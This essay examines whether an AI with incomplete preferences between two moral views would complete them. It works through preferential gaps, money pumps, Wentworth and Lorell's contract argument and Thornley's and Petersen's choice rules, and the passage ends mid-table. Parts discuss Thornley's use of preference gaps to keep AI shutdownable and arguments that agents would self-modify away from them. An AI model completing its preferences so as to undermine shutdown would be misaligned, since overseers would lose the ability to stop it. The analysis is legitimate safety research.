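# Would an AI That Cannot Compare Moral Views Complete Its Own Preferences?

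## What a preferential gap between moral views is

An agent has incomplete preferences when, for at least one pair of options, it neither prefers one to the other nor regards the two as equally good. The standard theory of rational choice excludes such agents because it assumes that a rational agent can rank any two options, an assumption economists call completeness. Economists and philosophers have argued over this assumption since at least the 1960s. AI safety researchers took up the subject later because of a practical worry about whether an AI system with incomplete preferences would leave them incomplete or modify itself to complete them.

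Moral disagreement could create such holes. Suppose a foundation gives an AI a budget to allocate, and the AI works with two moral views. A moral view is a theory or outlook that ranks outcomes, here by scoring them. The human view counts only human welfare, while the animal view counts the welfare of all sentient animals, including people. Each view can rank everything the budget might buy, but the AI has no agreed exchange rate between them, meaning a figure for how much of what one view values equals a unit of what the other values. The example and its numbers are illustrative. The published work on AI and incomplete preferences concerns abstract agents or the problem of getting AI systems to accept shutdown, so applying it to rival moral views is an inference.

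### Telling a gap from a tie

In *The Shutdown Problem*, the philosopher Thornley defines preference by behavior. An agent prefers X to Y if it would reliably choose X when offered both, and it lacks a preference if it would sometimes choose X and sometimes Y. An agent can lack a preference in two importantly different ways.

Indifference is a lack of preference that any improvement or worsening, however small, would break. Thornley's example is a pair of envelopes with three dollar bills in each: add a fourth bill to one envelope and everybody wants that one. A preferential gap is a lack of preference that survives some small improvement or worsening. *There are no coherence theorems*, an essay disputing that any theorem forces advanced AI to have complete preferences, illustrates it with a choice between a Fabergé egg and the return of a long-lost wedding album. Throw in a dollar with the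 egg and the chooser may be exactly as torn as before. So the way to find out which condition an agent is in is to sweeten one option slightly and look again. (Textbooks usually define both conditions through weak preference, "at least as preferred as": under indifference each option is at least as preferred as the other, under a gap neither is. Thornley notes that the two sets of definitions agree if weak preference is transitive and if every textbook gap has some improvement or worsening that would expose it.)

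The AI has three options for its budget. Option A is a programme that makes poultry cheaper for poor households. It scores 10 on the human view. On the animal view, the households' gain also counts, but the suffering of the extra birds cancels it out, so the score is 0. With the human score first, A = (10, 0). Option A+ is the same programme with slightly more funding. It scores 11 on the human view and still 0 on the animal view, because the added benefit to people and the added harm to birds again cancel out, so A+ = (11, 0). Option B spends the money on better conditions for farmed birds and scores (0, 10).

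A weight w on the human view, with 1 − w on the animal view, expresses an exchange rate. An option's overall score is w times its human score plus (1 − w) times its animal score, so A comes to 10w, A+ to 11w and B to 10(1 − w). Suppose the AI can rule out extreme weights but can get no further than a range from 0.4 to 0.6. One point on the human view is then worth somewhere between two-thirds of a point and one and a half points on the animal view. Four weights from inside the range give these results:

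| Weight on the human view | A | A+ | B | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 4.5 | 4.95 | 5.5 | B, then A+, then A |
| 0.48 | 4.8 | 5.28 | 5.2 | A+, then B, then A |
| 0.50 | 5 | 5.5 | 5 | A+, then A and B level |
| 0.55 | 5.5 | 6.05 | 4.5 | A+, then A, then B |

A+ ranks above A in every row, as it would at any weight above zero, while B's rank varies from first to last. The AI therefore prefers A+ to A but has no preference between A and B. This lack of preference is a preferential gap because it remains when A is improved to A+.

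Each row is also a completion of the AI's preferences, meaning a full ranking that keeps every preference the AI already has and fills the gaps. The rows agree only on how A+ compares with A. An AI that completed its preferences by settling on one row would be taking a moral position it had not held before.

Bales, Cohen and Handfield give a more formal version of the sweetening test in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*. Two things are equal in value only if neither is better and whatever is better than one is also better than the other. A+ is better than A but not better than B, so A and B cannot be equal. In their example, someone can save either their mother from a flood or their father from an avalanche, and the government offers free grief counselling only to relatives of flood victims. The counselling makes saving the father marginally better than it would otherwise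 be, because the mother would then die in the flood, but it seems absurd that this should decide which parent to save.

### Sets of utility functions and the unanimity rule

An ordinary utility function gives each option one real number, and the agent prefers one option to another exactly when its number is higher. No such function can represent the AI's preferences. Its lack of preference between A and B would require u(A) = u(B), and its lack of preference between A+ and B would require u(A+) = u(B), so u(A+) would equal u(A). But the AI prefers A+ to A, which requires u(A+) > u(A). In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) attributes the contradiction to the representation and sees nothing wrong with the preferences. Bales and colleagues attribute it to the real numbers. Any two real numbers are either equal or one is larger, so they cannot represent two options that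 are neither equal nor ranked.

One repair is to weaken the requirement on the function. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a counterpart to the standard theory for agents who cannot compare every pair of options. In it, a preferred option always has the higher number, but an option with a higher number is not always preferred. For example, the row for w = 0.5 puts A+ at 5.5 and B at 5, but the AI does not prefer A+ to B. One of the article's theorems was false as stated. Aumann (1964), in a correction, showed that the theorem holds when a finite number of linear functions defines the preference order. This covers the AI here, because the functions for w = 0.4 and w = 0.6 are enough to define its order.

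A set of functions keeps information that a single function of that kind loses, namely which pairs the agent really ranks. In *Expected Utility Without the Completeness Axiom*, Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok proved that a set of utility functions can represent an agent's preferences over lotteries, meaning probability distributions over outcomes, if those preferences meet the standard axioms apart from completeness and the space of prizes is mathematically well behaved (a compact metric space). The agent regards one lottery as at least as good as another exactly when every function in the set gives it at least as high an expected utility. The set is unique in a sense that they make precise.

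For the AI, the set contains one function for each weight w from 0.4 to 0.6, and each weight counts as a view. A unanimity rule turns the set into preferences. The AI prefers one option to another only if every view ranks it at least as high and some view ranks it higher. Checking weights 0.4 and 0.6 is enough, because overall scores change in a straight line as w changes.

The wording "at least as high" matters when a view leaves some things unranked. The philosopher Hedden, writing about the parallel Pareto principle for people's welfare, observes that many well-known authors say "not worse" instead. In such cases that wording gives a stronger principle, and Hedden shows that it leads to cycles, in which each of several things is better than the next and the last is better than the first. The two wordings are equivalent if both of the AI's views put a number on everything, but some views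 have gaps of their own. Thornley mentions Bader's "same-number utilitarianism", on which populations of different sizes are not comparable.

### A narrow range of rates, and no rate at all

With weights confined to between 0.4 and 0.6, the AI's gap covers every human score for A strictly between 6⅔ and 15, where the AI has no preference between A and B. At 15, A ties with B at w = 0.4 and wins at every other admissible weight, so the AI prefers A. At 6⅔, B ties with A at w = 0.6 and wins at every other admissible weight, so the AI prefers B.

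If an AI has no exchange rate at all, every weight from 0 to 1 is admissible, and the unanimity rule comes down to consulting the two moral views themselves. A programme that scored (1,000, 0) would still not beat B, and neither would one with a human score of a million, because the animal view ranks B above both. Thornley, borrowing a distinction from Bader, calls preferences locally incomplete if a big enough change would close the gap and globally incomplete if no change would. Agents that satisfy Thornley's condition, Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), have no preference between courses of action that end in shutdown at different times, and their incompleteness is global. The AI without an exchange rate is a mixed case. No increase in A's human score would make it beat B, but an increase of 10 in A's animal score would, since neither view would then rank B above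 A.

Having no exchange rate between moral views is different from giving one view strict priority, though the two are easy to confuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* reports James Griffin's term for strict priority, "trumping", which means that any amount of one value outweighs any amount of the other. An AI for which human welfare trumped everything else would also have no ordinary exchange rate, but it would prefer A to B outright, so it would have no gap to fill.

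### Where the gap comes from

The pattern of A, A+ and B does not show why the AI fails to rank them. Perhaps a correct exchange rate exists and the AI does not know it. But this ignorance produces a gap only if the AI is also unable or unwilling to put definite probabilities on the weights. If it thought all weights between 0.4 and 0.6 equally likely, it could average them and get 0.5. At that weight A and B tie and A+ beats B, so the AI would simply be indifferent between A and B.

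*Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (2012) distinguishes "indecisiveness in beliefs", which economists model with a set of probabilities, from "indecisiveness in tastes", which they model with one probability distribution and a set of utilities. In *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, Nau (2006) develops a system that allows imprecision in both. If moral uncertainty behaves like other uncertainty, doubt about a correct exchange rate looks like indecisiveness in beliefs.

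There may also be no fact about how gains to people trade off against gains to birds, in which case the AI's position is closer to indecisive taste. Or "better than" may be vague, as "tall" is, and A and B may be a borderline case. *The small improvement argument* (2008) objects that the sweetening test cannot separate true incomparability from indeterminacy caused by vague words. John Broome has argued that if there is vagueness, there is no room for incomparability. *Incommensurability and Vagueness* casts doubt on that argument and offers a formal model that allows for both.

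Parity is a more surprising candidate. In *The possibility of parity*, Chang (2002) argues that two things can stand in a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good: they can be "on a par". On this account the AI has compared A with B, and the result is that they are on a par. In *Parity, interval value, and choice*, Chang also proves that parity is incompatible with representing value by intervals of numbers. The example shows one way intervals can mislead. As the weight varies, A's overall score runs from 4 to 6 and A+'s from 4.4 to 6.6. Because these intervals overlap, a rule that ranks one option above another only when its whole interval lies higher would leave A and A+ unranked, even though A+ scores higher at every weight. A set of utility functions avoids this mistake, but it is less clear whether it captures everything Chang means by parity.

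Bales and colleagues ignore the distinction between parity and incomparability, which is reasonable enough for their purpose of saying what an agent may choose. The source of a gap matters more when we ask whether an AI should fill it. An AI that does not know the right exchange rate has something to find out. If there is no fact about the rate, the AI invents whatever rate it adopts. And if A and B are on a par, every completion is wrong about them, because it must rank one above the other or rank them equal.

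### Would a fully informed agent have gaps?

Sceptics suspect that all apparent gaps are due to ignorance. On their account, the extra dollar fails to decide between the egg and the album only because the chooser can predict only roughly what either would be worth to them, with a margin of error far larger than a dollar. With perfect information, the chooser would either prefer one of the two or value them exactly equally, in which case an extra dollar would decide between them.

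Thornley replies that this is a strong claim to make about every pair of options, and that ordinary cases are evidence against it. His example uses three flavours of ice cream: pistachio, mint, and the same mint with chocolate chips. A person can prefer mint choc chip to mint and still have no preference between pistachio and either of them, and it is hard to think what more this person needs to know about ice cream. If preference simply means reliable choice, then somebody who picks at random between pistachio and each of the mints, but always takes mint choc chip over plain mint, has incomplete preferences by definition.

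Appealing to the definition establishes that an agent can behave as if it had gaps, which may be all that an engineer needs, but not that a fully informed agent would go on behaving that way. In the moral case, the objection works only if there is a correct exchange rate, w, for the AI to know. Full information would then include w and close the AI's gap between A and B. Without a correct rate, the AI could know everything about the households and the birds and be no closer to ranking A and B. Real systems will fall short of full information anyway. Bales and colleagues point out that an agent's actions have infinitely many possible outcomes and that no finite agent can keep coherent preferences over all of them, which suggests that any actual AI would have some gaps even if an ideal one had none.

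### What an agent may do at a gap

The AI must allocate the budget even when it has a preferential gap, and how it chooses will affect how much it loses because of its gaps over a series of decisions. Bales and colleagues find it very plausible that, when outcomes are certain, a rational agent must pick a maximal option, meaning one that is not worse than any other available option. From A, A+ and B, the AI may not take A, but the requirement doesn't determine whether it should take A+ or B.

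The AI might give up its current option only for one that it prefers. If the budget already funds B, the AI turns down both A and A+; if it funds A, the AI turns down B and accepts A+. Several economists and AI researchers understand a lack of preference in this way. Thornley objects that some choices have no obvious status quo, and a new budget that funds nothing yet would be an example.

Thornley's own agents choose at random between two options when they have a preferential gap between them. Such an AI would sometimes fund A and sometimes B, and likewise with A+ and B, but it would always choose A+ over A. The sign of a gap is that the AI still chooses at random after one option has improved. An indifferent agent may also choose at random between A and B, but it would stop once one of them improved.

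Or the AI might choose arbitrarily, by taking whatever comes first on the list or following a habit left over from training. *There are no coherence theorems* warns against inferring indifference from this, because an agent that has to choose will choose something whether or not it regards the options as equal. But a fixed habit is a problem for the behavioural definition of preference. If the AI always resolves a choice between A and B in favour of the human view, it reliably chooses A, and by that definition prefers A to B. The gap is gone, although the AI never decided to fill it and still has no opinion about the exchange rate.

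## How gaps lose opportunities, and the contract that would fill them

An AI that makes only one choice can settle the gap between A and B however it likes. But if it makes two, choices that each look acceptable can add up to an opportunity loss, which means the agent ends up with one outcome when it could have had another that it prefers. Philosophers test preferences for this weakness with money pumps, which are sequences of offers that leave an agent worse off by its own standards, even though it knew from the start which offers would come.

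### Souring and sweetening

Suppose the foundation has provisionally given its budget to the poultry programme, A = (10, 0), and the AI can still move the money. Let A− = (9, 0) be the same programme with slightly less funding. The AI prefers A to A−, but it has no preference between A− and B, the programme for farmed birds, because a human score of 9 still lies inside the gap.

In the souring sequence, the AI may swap A for B and then B for A−. Neither swap goes against a preference, but if the AI makes both, it ends up with A− when it could have kept A. Chang suggested this sequence in 1997, according to *There are no coherence theorems*.

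The sweetening sequence opens with the same offer of B for A, but the later offer is A+ for B. The AI loses out if it refuses B, because it is then never offered A+ and ends with A when two swaps would have given it A+.

An AI that gives up its current option only for one it prefers keeps A in every souring sequence, so it never ends up with A−. For the same reason, it misses A+ in every sweetening sequence. Tossing a fair coin at each gap doesn't prevent either loss. The AI then ends with A− in a quarter of souring sequences, and in half of sweetening sequences it stops at A and misses A+.

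### Forced losses and permitted ones

Neither sequence forces the AI to lose anything. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, a defence of completeness and the other axioms of expected utility theory, Gustafsson (2022) calls a money pump "forcing" if rationality requires the agent to go along with it at every step. Agents with cyclic preferences can face forcing pumps, but souring is not forcing, because an AI that has swapped A for B may rationally keep B. Gustafsson grants that this makes souring a poor scheme for an exploiter, who might trade B for A and get nothing more.

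*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, a formal study of agents with gaps, calls an agent unexploitable if no sequence of offers can force it into a sure loss. It calls an agent opportunistic if its preferences never even permit it to accept a sure loss or pass up a sure gain. When outcomes are certain, even a short-sighted agent with gaps is unexploitable, so long as it never picks an option when it prefers another on offer and its preferences contain no cycle that includes a strict preference. The sweetening sequence shows that the same agent need not be opportunistic.

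Gustafsson nevertheless constructs a forcing pump against an agent that has gaps and looks ahead. The AI holds A and receives up to four offers in a fixed order: A−, then a still worse A−− at (8, 0), then B, then a worsened B− at (0, 9). The scores are illustrative, but the order of the offers is Gustafsson's. Accepting any offer ends the sequence, and refusing all four leaves the AI with A.

The AI reasons backwards. At the fourth offer it would have a gap between A and B−, so it might take B−. Refusing B at the third offer therefore risks ending with B−, which is worse than B, and cannot lead to anything the AI prefers to B. A cautious AI would take B. At the second offer, the AI is therefore choosing between A−− and B. It has a gap between those too, so it might take A−−. Refusing A− at the first offer therefore risks ending with A−−, and the best the AI can expect from refusing is B,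 which it does not prefer to A−. So it accepts A−, although it already held A and could have kept it.

A short-sighted AI would do better at the start of this sequence. It compares A− and A−− with the A it holds and refuses both. It might later refuse B and then accept B−, which would be a loss, but nothing forces it to. So the gap alone does not force a loss. For the pump to work, the AI must also plan cautiously and treat each later choice as unaffected by what it turned down before. An AI that could commit to refusing every offer would keep A.

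### The same loss without a trader

Prices that change from year to year can do the same damage even if no one sets a trap. Suppose the AI has $100 to spend in each of two rounds. In round 1, a dollar buys either 1 human unit (a point on the human view) or 4 animal units (points on the animal view). In round 2, a dollar buys either 4 human units or 1 animal unit. As with A and B, each purchase raises one score and leaves the other unchanged.

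| Plan | Round 1 | Round 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split the money evenly each time | (50, 200) | (200, 50) | (250, 250) |
| Spend on animals first, then on people | (0, 400) | (400, 0) | (400, 400) |

An AI with no exchange rate has no preference between any two ways of dividing the money in either round, because every extra human unit means fewer animal units. Splitting the money evenly in both rounds leaves both scores 150 lower than they could have been with the same money. But an even split looks fair in each round, and within a single round neither view's supporters can propose a change that the other side would welcome.

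An AI that has narrowed the weight on the human view to between 0.4 and 0.6 avoids this problem. Even at 0.6, a dollar spent on animals in round 1 is worth 4 × 0.4 = 1.6, while a dollar spent on people is worth 0.6. Every admissible weight therefore favours animals in round 1 and, by the same arithmetic, people in round 2. The AI reaches (400, 400) by choosing one round at a time, and its preferences remain incomplete. At these prices, both rounds present a gap only if some admissible weights are above 0.8 and others are below 0.2.

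Charitable funders face this problem in practice. Sempere (2023), in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, considers a funder that allocates a fixed sum to each cause every year. The grants it only just makes and those it only just declines bound its implied exchange rate between causes. In Sempere's example, one year's decisions imply that a unit of good in the green cause is worth between 0.2 and 0.6 units in the red cause. Another year's grants can imply a range that doesn't overlap the first. In that case, the funder could have achieved more in both causes by moving money to one in the first year and to the other in the second.

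Sempere suggests that the two sides could trade funding or negotiate a fixed exchange rate in advance, but objects that a negotiated rate would depend on accidents such as which side bargains harder. Finding the missed gains also takes research into how the causes compare, though Sempere thinks the cost would be small for a foundation with tens of billions of dollars.

In the two-round example, an AI that adopted equal weights would reach (400, 400), though some other weights would not suit both views. An AI that kept its gaps could also reach (400, 400) by choosing one plan for both rounds. The argument that follows is about an AI that decides on each offer separately.

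### A contract between vetoes

Around 2019, the AI researcher John Wentworth argued that an agent unwilling to trade in either direction between two options isn't necessarily wasting anything. Wentworth and Lorell (2023) retract this in *Why Not Subagents?* and credit Nate Soares with the idea that changed Wentworth's mind. They now claim that an agent with gaps in its preferences can do better, by its own original preferences, if it commits itself to a more complete set. They offer the argument as an intuitive sketch and hope someone else will make it rigorous.

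They picture the agent as a committee. Each member ranks all the options, and the committee gives up what it has only if every member prefers the replacement. In their example, the committee is John and David, who are sharing a pizza. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John ranks anchovy last and David ranks it first. If they have mushroom and are offered anchovy, John vetoes the trade. If they have anchovy and are offered pepperoni, David vetoes it. So they can't get from mushroom to pepperoni by trading for anchovy first, even though both would prefer the result.

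So they make a contract before any offers arrive. John gives up his veto on trading mushroom for anchovy, and David gives up his on trading anchovy for pepperoni. Together they now have a full ranking of the toppings, but the contract may be a bad bargain for one of them. If they are offered pepperoni for their anchovy far more often than anchovy for their mushroom, David keeps losing the anchovy he likes and seldom gets any in return. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by choosing at random which vetoes lapse.

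Applying the contract to moral views is an inference, since a view cannot sign one. The AI can bind itself instead. Suppose it follows the veto rule, moving the budget only when the unanimity rule favours the move. A then corresponds to mushroom, A+ to pepperoni and B to anchovy. Wentworth and Lorell call preferences strongly incomplete if they contain this pattern, in which the agent prefers one option to another and has no preference between a third option and either of them.

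The randomised contract adds up to two preferences. With probability p the AI comes to prefer B to A, and with probability q it comes to prefer A+ to B. It draws the lots once, before it trades. A higher p makes the AI end with B more often, and a higher q makes it end with B less often. The search for the right values starts with both at 1. If the AI then ends with B more often than it would without the contract, lowering p while q stays at 1 can bring the probability of B back to its original value. If it ends with B less often, lowering q while p stays at 1 can do the same. The probability of B changes without jumps, so by the intermediate value theorem it must equal its original value at some point. At that point, the only change is that some probability has moved from A to A+.

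The other half of the argument is that an agent without strong incompleteness behaves like an ordinary utility maximiser. We can sort the options into groups within which the agent has no preference. Suppose it prefers X to Y, and Y′ is in Y's group. If it had no preference between X and Y′, then X, Y and Y′ would form the strongly incomplete pattern. If it preferred Y′ to X, it would also have to prefer Y′ to Y, but it has no preference between those two. So it must prefer X to Y′. The same reasoning extends to every pair of options from the two groups, so the agent can rank whole groups and use their positions as utilities.

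Wentworth and Lorell conclude that strongly incomplete preferences are unstable. As long as any strong incompleteness remains, some contract offers the agent an improvement, and these improvements run out only when the agent has become a utility maximiser. They also conclude that proposals for making an AI accept shutdown by using gaps in its preferences, such as Thornley's, will fail unless there is a way round this argument.

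### The contract in numbers

A small case shows the mechanism at work. The AI finds itself in one of three situations and receives at most one offer.

| Situation | Probability | Result under the veto rule | Result with p = 1 and q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds A, receives an offer of B | 0.3 | A | B |
| Holds B, receives an offer of A+ | 0.6 | B | A+ or B, with equal chances |
| Holds B, receives no offer | 0.1 | B | B |

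Under the veto rule, the AI has a 0.3 probability of ending with A and a 0.7 probability of ending with B. If it accepted every offer, the probability of B would fall to 0.4, so the recipe keeps p at 1 and lowers q. The probability of B is then 1 − 0.6q, which equals 0.7 when q is 0.5. The contract leaves the probability of B at 0.7 and moves the other 0.3 from A to A+.

The contract raises the AI's expected human score from 3 to 3.3 and leaves its expected animal score at 7, so it is better under the unanimity rule. Accepting every offer without the lottery would raise the human score to 6.6 but lower the animal score from 7 to 4.

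But no individual run in this case goes from A to A+. An AI that starts with A ends with B, and only an AI that starts with B ends with A+. Each swap crosses a gap, raising one score and lowering the other, and the gain appears only when the AI adds up the scores across all the situations it might have been in. The AI therefore has to bind itself before it knows which situation it is in. Once it learns that it holds A and that the offer is B, the contract requires a swap that lowers the human score from 10 to 0, with no remaining chance of a gain on that score.

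To count the contract as an improvement, the AI must therefore judge gambles by how likely they make each outcome, without comparing their results situation by situation. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson, 2025) discusses a principle for comparing gambles when preferences have gaps. The AI needs no separate principle if it already ranks gambles by expected score at every admissible weight w, because the contract adds 0.3w to the overall score and w is always above zero.

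### What the contract takes for granted

The AI gains from adding the missing preference only if both offers have some chance of arriving. If one has none, the AI can still add the preference, but it has no reason to prefer its completed preferences to the old ones. For example, if it spends its budget on B and cannot get the money back, no offer of A+ can follow, so agreeing to accept one gains it nothing. Many moral choices are irreversible in this way.

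Even fairly likely offers may not make such a contract possible. Consider an AI that always starts with A, always receives an offer of B, and after accepting it has an even chance of receiving an offer of A+. Under the veto rule, it never ends with B. If it accepts the first offer, it will sometimes end with B, so no contract can move probability from A to A+ while keeping the frequency of B at zero. Accepting both offers whenever they come changes the expected scores from (10, 0) to (5.5, 5), which trades one view against the other and does not improve the score on the human view. The intermediate-value step tacitly assumes that B would become less frequent if the AI were more willing to leave it. That requires the AI to hold B some of the time already, as it does in the table.

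The parties must also agree on how likely the offers are. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that people with different beliefs may find no contract that attracts them both, though they add that such people could also make bets or buy insurance from each other. The numerical case leaves little room for disagreement. With p at 1, the contract does not lower the human score if q is at least 5/11 (about 0.45), and does not lower the animal score if q is at most 0.5. If David's counterpart, an advocate for the animal view, put the probability of the first situation at 0.25 and that of the second still at 0.6, the upper limit would fall to about 0.42 and no value of q would satisfy both sides. Such disagreement is easier to avoid between two moral views inside one AI than between two people, because the AI can evaluate both views with the same beliefs.

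Bargaining could also break down, which Wentworth and Lorell treat as the one way the agent might keep a needlessly poor arrangement. At q = 0.5 the whole gain goes to the human score, giving (3.3, 7). At q = 5/11 it all goes to the animal score, giving about (3, 7.27). Choosing between these two contracts means choosing between the views, and the AI has no preference between them. An AI willing to pick arbitrarily can take either contract and be better off. But if it insists on a principled division of the gain before it signs, it needs an exchange rate between the two views, which it lacks.

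The oddest assumption is that an agent following the veto rule treats each offer as if it were the last, yet considers all the offers to come when it evaluates the contract. Wentworth and Lorell call this being "inconsistently myopic" and give two answers. The first is that evolution, a training process or a designer with foresight might fix the preferences of an agent that lacks foresight. The second is that the agent could be far-sighted throughout and value each option partly for what it could later trade it for. A committee that dislikes mushroom pizza, for example, might still accept one if vegetarians nearby were offering sausage in exchange. These values change as time runs out and news arrives, so Wentworth and Lorell think the agent would probably have to commit to a policy for responding to changes rather than to a fixed ranking.

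### Thornley's reply: whose reason is it?

Thornley emphasizes the difference between those two answers. A short-sighted AI loses A+ without knowing that A+ was available, so it has no reason to change its preferences. Thornley compares this to not buying a lottery ticket that, unknown to you, would have won. A far-sighted AI can see that B leads to A+, take the first swap for that reason, and avoid the loss while keeping its gaps.

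Thornley reads Wentworth and Lorell as showing what a far-sighted designer could gain by completing a short-sighted agent's preferences. He finds this result interesting, but does not take it as evidence that advanced agents would complete their own preferences. If gaps help keep an AI willing to shut down, a far-sighted designer also has a reason to leave them in, although Thornley allows that training might make them hard to preserve.

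He also doubts that the designer always gains. Suppose a short-sighted AI will face one of two sequences, each with probability 0.5, and both begin with a choice between A and B. In the first, choosing B leads to an offer of A+, so the AI loses out if it chooses A. In the second, choosing A leads to an offer of B+, an improved version of B, so the AI loses out if it chooses B. If the AI chooses A with probability r, its chance of losing out is 0.5r + 0.5(1 − r), which is 0.5 for any r. The designer therefore can't reduce that chance by committing the AI to always choosing A or always choosing B.

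This counts against the claim that completing preferences must make losses rarer. It is a weaker objection to the contract if we judge by the probability of each outcome, as Wentworth and Lorell do. Let B+ be (0, 11), and suppose the AI tosses a coin at every gap, including the later choices. Its expected scores are (5.125, 5.125). The designer could instead draw lots between two completions: one that ranks A+ above B and B above A, and one that ranks B+ above A and A above B. The AI then always accepts the improved option if it reaches the later choice. This raises its expected scores on both views, to (5.25, 5.25), though its chance of a loss is still 0.5.

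The designer can reduce the chance of a loss if one sequence is more likely than the other. If the sequence with A+ has probability 0.6 and the one with B+ has probability 0.4, committing the AI to B reduces that chance to 0.4. Thornley points out that the designer cannot reduce it further without giving the AI foresight, and in his view an AI with foresight doesn't need the commitment. Wentworth answers that an AI may still not know which offers it will receive, however far it looks ahead.

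## Whether planning ahead removes the reason to complete

Thornley's claim that a far-sighted AI can avoid losses and keep its preferential gaps depends on a rule for choosing between whole plans. Such a rule is easy to state when the AI knows which offers it will receive, but harder to defend when it has to guess.

### Comparing where plans end

Thornley's Caprice Rule takes its name from a similar rule that Brian Weatherson proposed for agents with several probability functions. An AI following Thornley's rule considers every available sequence of choices and the result of each. It discards a sequence if another has a better result under the unanimity rule, then chooses arbitrarily among the rest.

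| Offers | Possible results | Discarded | Still permissible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souring: B for A, then A− for B | A, B, A− | A−, because A is better | A, B |
| Sweetening: B for A, then A+ for B | A, B, A+ | A, because A+ is better | B, A+ |

In the souring sequence, the AI may keep A, or swap it for B and stop. In the sweetening sequence, it must accept B, and may then keep B or swap it for A+. It avoids both losses without ranking B against any other option. The gap in its preferences remains, because B is permissible whether the alternative is A or A+. In the two budget rounds, the same rule rules out the even split in favour of the plan that reaches (400, 400).

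In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen presents a more formal rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality (DSM). It refines Strong Maximality, a rule for single choices from Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). Bradley argued that rationality requires neither complete nor transitive preferences, and proposed the rule for agents whose preferences contain no cycle with a strict preference in it. Under Strong Maximality, the agent first discards every option that it likes less than another. It then discards any remaining option that it regards as exactly as good as one it has already discarded. The second step changes nothing for an AI that scores everything, since any option that ties with A at every weight is already worse than A+.

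Petersen's rule applies this test to plans and also takes earlier options into account. At each choice, the AI starts with the plans that are acceptable from its current position and rules out any that was worse than another plan when both were available. Suppose it has swapped A for B and is now offered A−. It has no preference between B and A−, but A− was worse than A when A was available, so the AI keeps B.

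The memory also protects the AI against Gustafsson's four offers, which led a cautious AI to give up A for A−. If the AI refuses B at the third offer, it cannot accept B− at the fourth, because B was better. It can work out in advance that refusing B leaves it with A, so it has no reason to settle for A−− at the second offer or A− at the first. It either keeps A throughout or takes B.

### Three kinds of planner

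Decision theorists disagree about how an agent should treat its own future choices, so Petersen tests the rule on three kinds of planner. A naive planner picks an acceptable plan, takes the first step, and then plans again from its new position. A sophisticated planner predicts what it will choose at the last step, uses that prediction to choose at the step before, and works back to the present. A resolute planner, a type that McClennen introduced in 1990, chooses a plan at the start and carries it out even at steps where it would otherwise choose differently.

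| Planner | When it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain |
|---|---|
| Naive, with DSM | Under certainty; under uncertainty, if no event's probability depends on what the agent plans to do after it |
| Sophisticated, with DSM | Under certainty and uncertainty, without that restriction |
| Resolute | Under certainty and uncertainty |

All three results assume that the agent's preferences contain no cycle that includes a strict preference. Petersen also assumes that the agent has precise probabilities, and some of the derivations require its preferences to stay the same over time.

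Petersen proves that, for the naive planner, any plan the agent accepts now will still be acceptable later, and any continuation it accepts later would have been acceptable at the start. The restriction on probabilities matters when somebody is predicting the agent's behaviour. For example, a donor who gives the foundation money only after forecasting how the AI will spend it would violate the restriction, because the probability of the gift would depend on the AI's plans for it. Agents with complete preferences need the same restriction, so it doesn't arise from gaps in preferences.

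Sophisticated planning is difficult at a gap because the AI cannot predict which option it will take there. Petersen adopts a method from the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz, in which the AI splits the problem into versions, one for each option it might take at the gap, solves each version and picks the solution it likes best. This method permits no losses under DSM, but it still permits some under ordinary Strong Maximality, because backward reasoning compares options at one point in the sequence at a time.

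The resolute planner never carries out a plan that was worse than another when it chose, so it avoids every such loss by construction. Petersen leaves out the formal derivation.

### Whether an old plan should count

Gustafsson rejects resolute choice. He holds that what an agent may rationally choose now depends on the options it can still reach, not on plans it made or options it turned down earlier.

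The objection is persuasive when the agent's preferences are cyclic. Suppose an agent prefers B to A, C to B and A− to C, but also prefers A to A−. To avoid trading from A through B and C to A−, it must refuse a swap that it wants, and it is fair to ask why an old plan should outweigh a present preference. Thornley replies that an agent with gaps in its preferences never has to refuse a swap that it wants. When the AI holds B and refuses A−, it overrides no preference, because it has none between the two and uses its earlier plan only to choose between them.

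This only partly answers Gustafsson. If two AIs both hold B and are offered A−, the one that gave up A to get B must refuse, while the one that has always held B may accept. Gustafsson would say that the same choices are rational for both because they have the same options. But an AI that wants to avoid ending with A− when it could have kept A has a reason to remember what it gave up, and it can act on that memory without giving up anything it prefers. Filling the gap in favour of B would also make it refuse A−, but would settle other choices between people and birds too, including many in which the AI risks no loss.

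### Offers that may never come

Wentworth points out that even a far-sighted AI may not know which offers it will receive, which is also his main complaint about the Caprice Rule. Small decision trees hide this difficulty because every branch is marked, and he suspects they make preference gaps look safer than they would be in a larger world.

Thornley extends the rule by letting the AI treat an uncertain future as a lottery. Suppose that if the AI swaps A for B, it has a 0.5 probability of then being offered A+, which it expects to accept with probability p. Swapping is then a lottery that yields A+ with probability 0.5p and B otherwise. If p is 0.2, the lottery's expected scores are (1.1, 9). At a weight of 0.4 on the human view, the lottery beats A by 5.84 to 4, and at a weight of 0.6 it loses by 4.26 to 6, so the AI has no preference and may do either. Even if the AI is sure to accept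 A+, the expected scores are (5.5, 5), and it still has no preference between the lottery and A.

So the AI may keep A, although an offer of A+ might have followed the swap. This looks like the old loss again:

| Plan | An offer of A+ would come | No offer would come |
|---|---|---|
| Keep A | A | A |
| Swap for B, then accept A+ if possible | A+ | B |

The second plan has a better result in one state of the world and a result that the AI does not disprefer in the other. Thornley argues that the AI still need not prefer the second plan, because statewise dominance differs from statewise pseudodominance. One gamble statewise dominates another if its result is at least as good in every state and better in some. It statewise pseudodominates the other if, in every state, its result is either at least as good or separated from the other's by a gap, and in some state it is better. An advanced agent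 will plausibly prefer a gamble that dominates, but it has no such reason to prefer one that merely pseudodominates. If no offer comes, keeping A secures 10 points on the human view, and the second plan gives them up.

Pseudodominance also runs in circles. The following gambles depend on a coin toss, with B− at (0, 9) and B+ at (0, 11):

| Gamble | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | B |
| 2 | B− | A+ |
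| 3 | A | A |
| 4 | A− | B+ |

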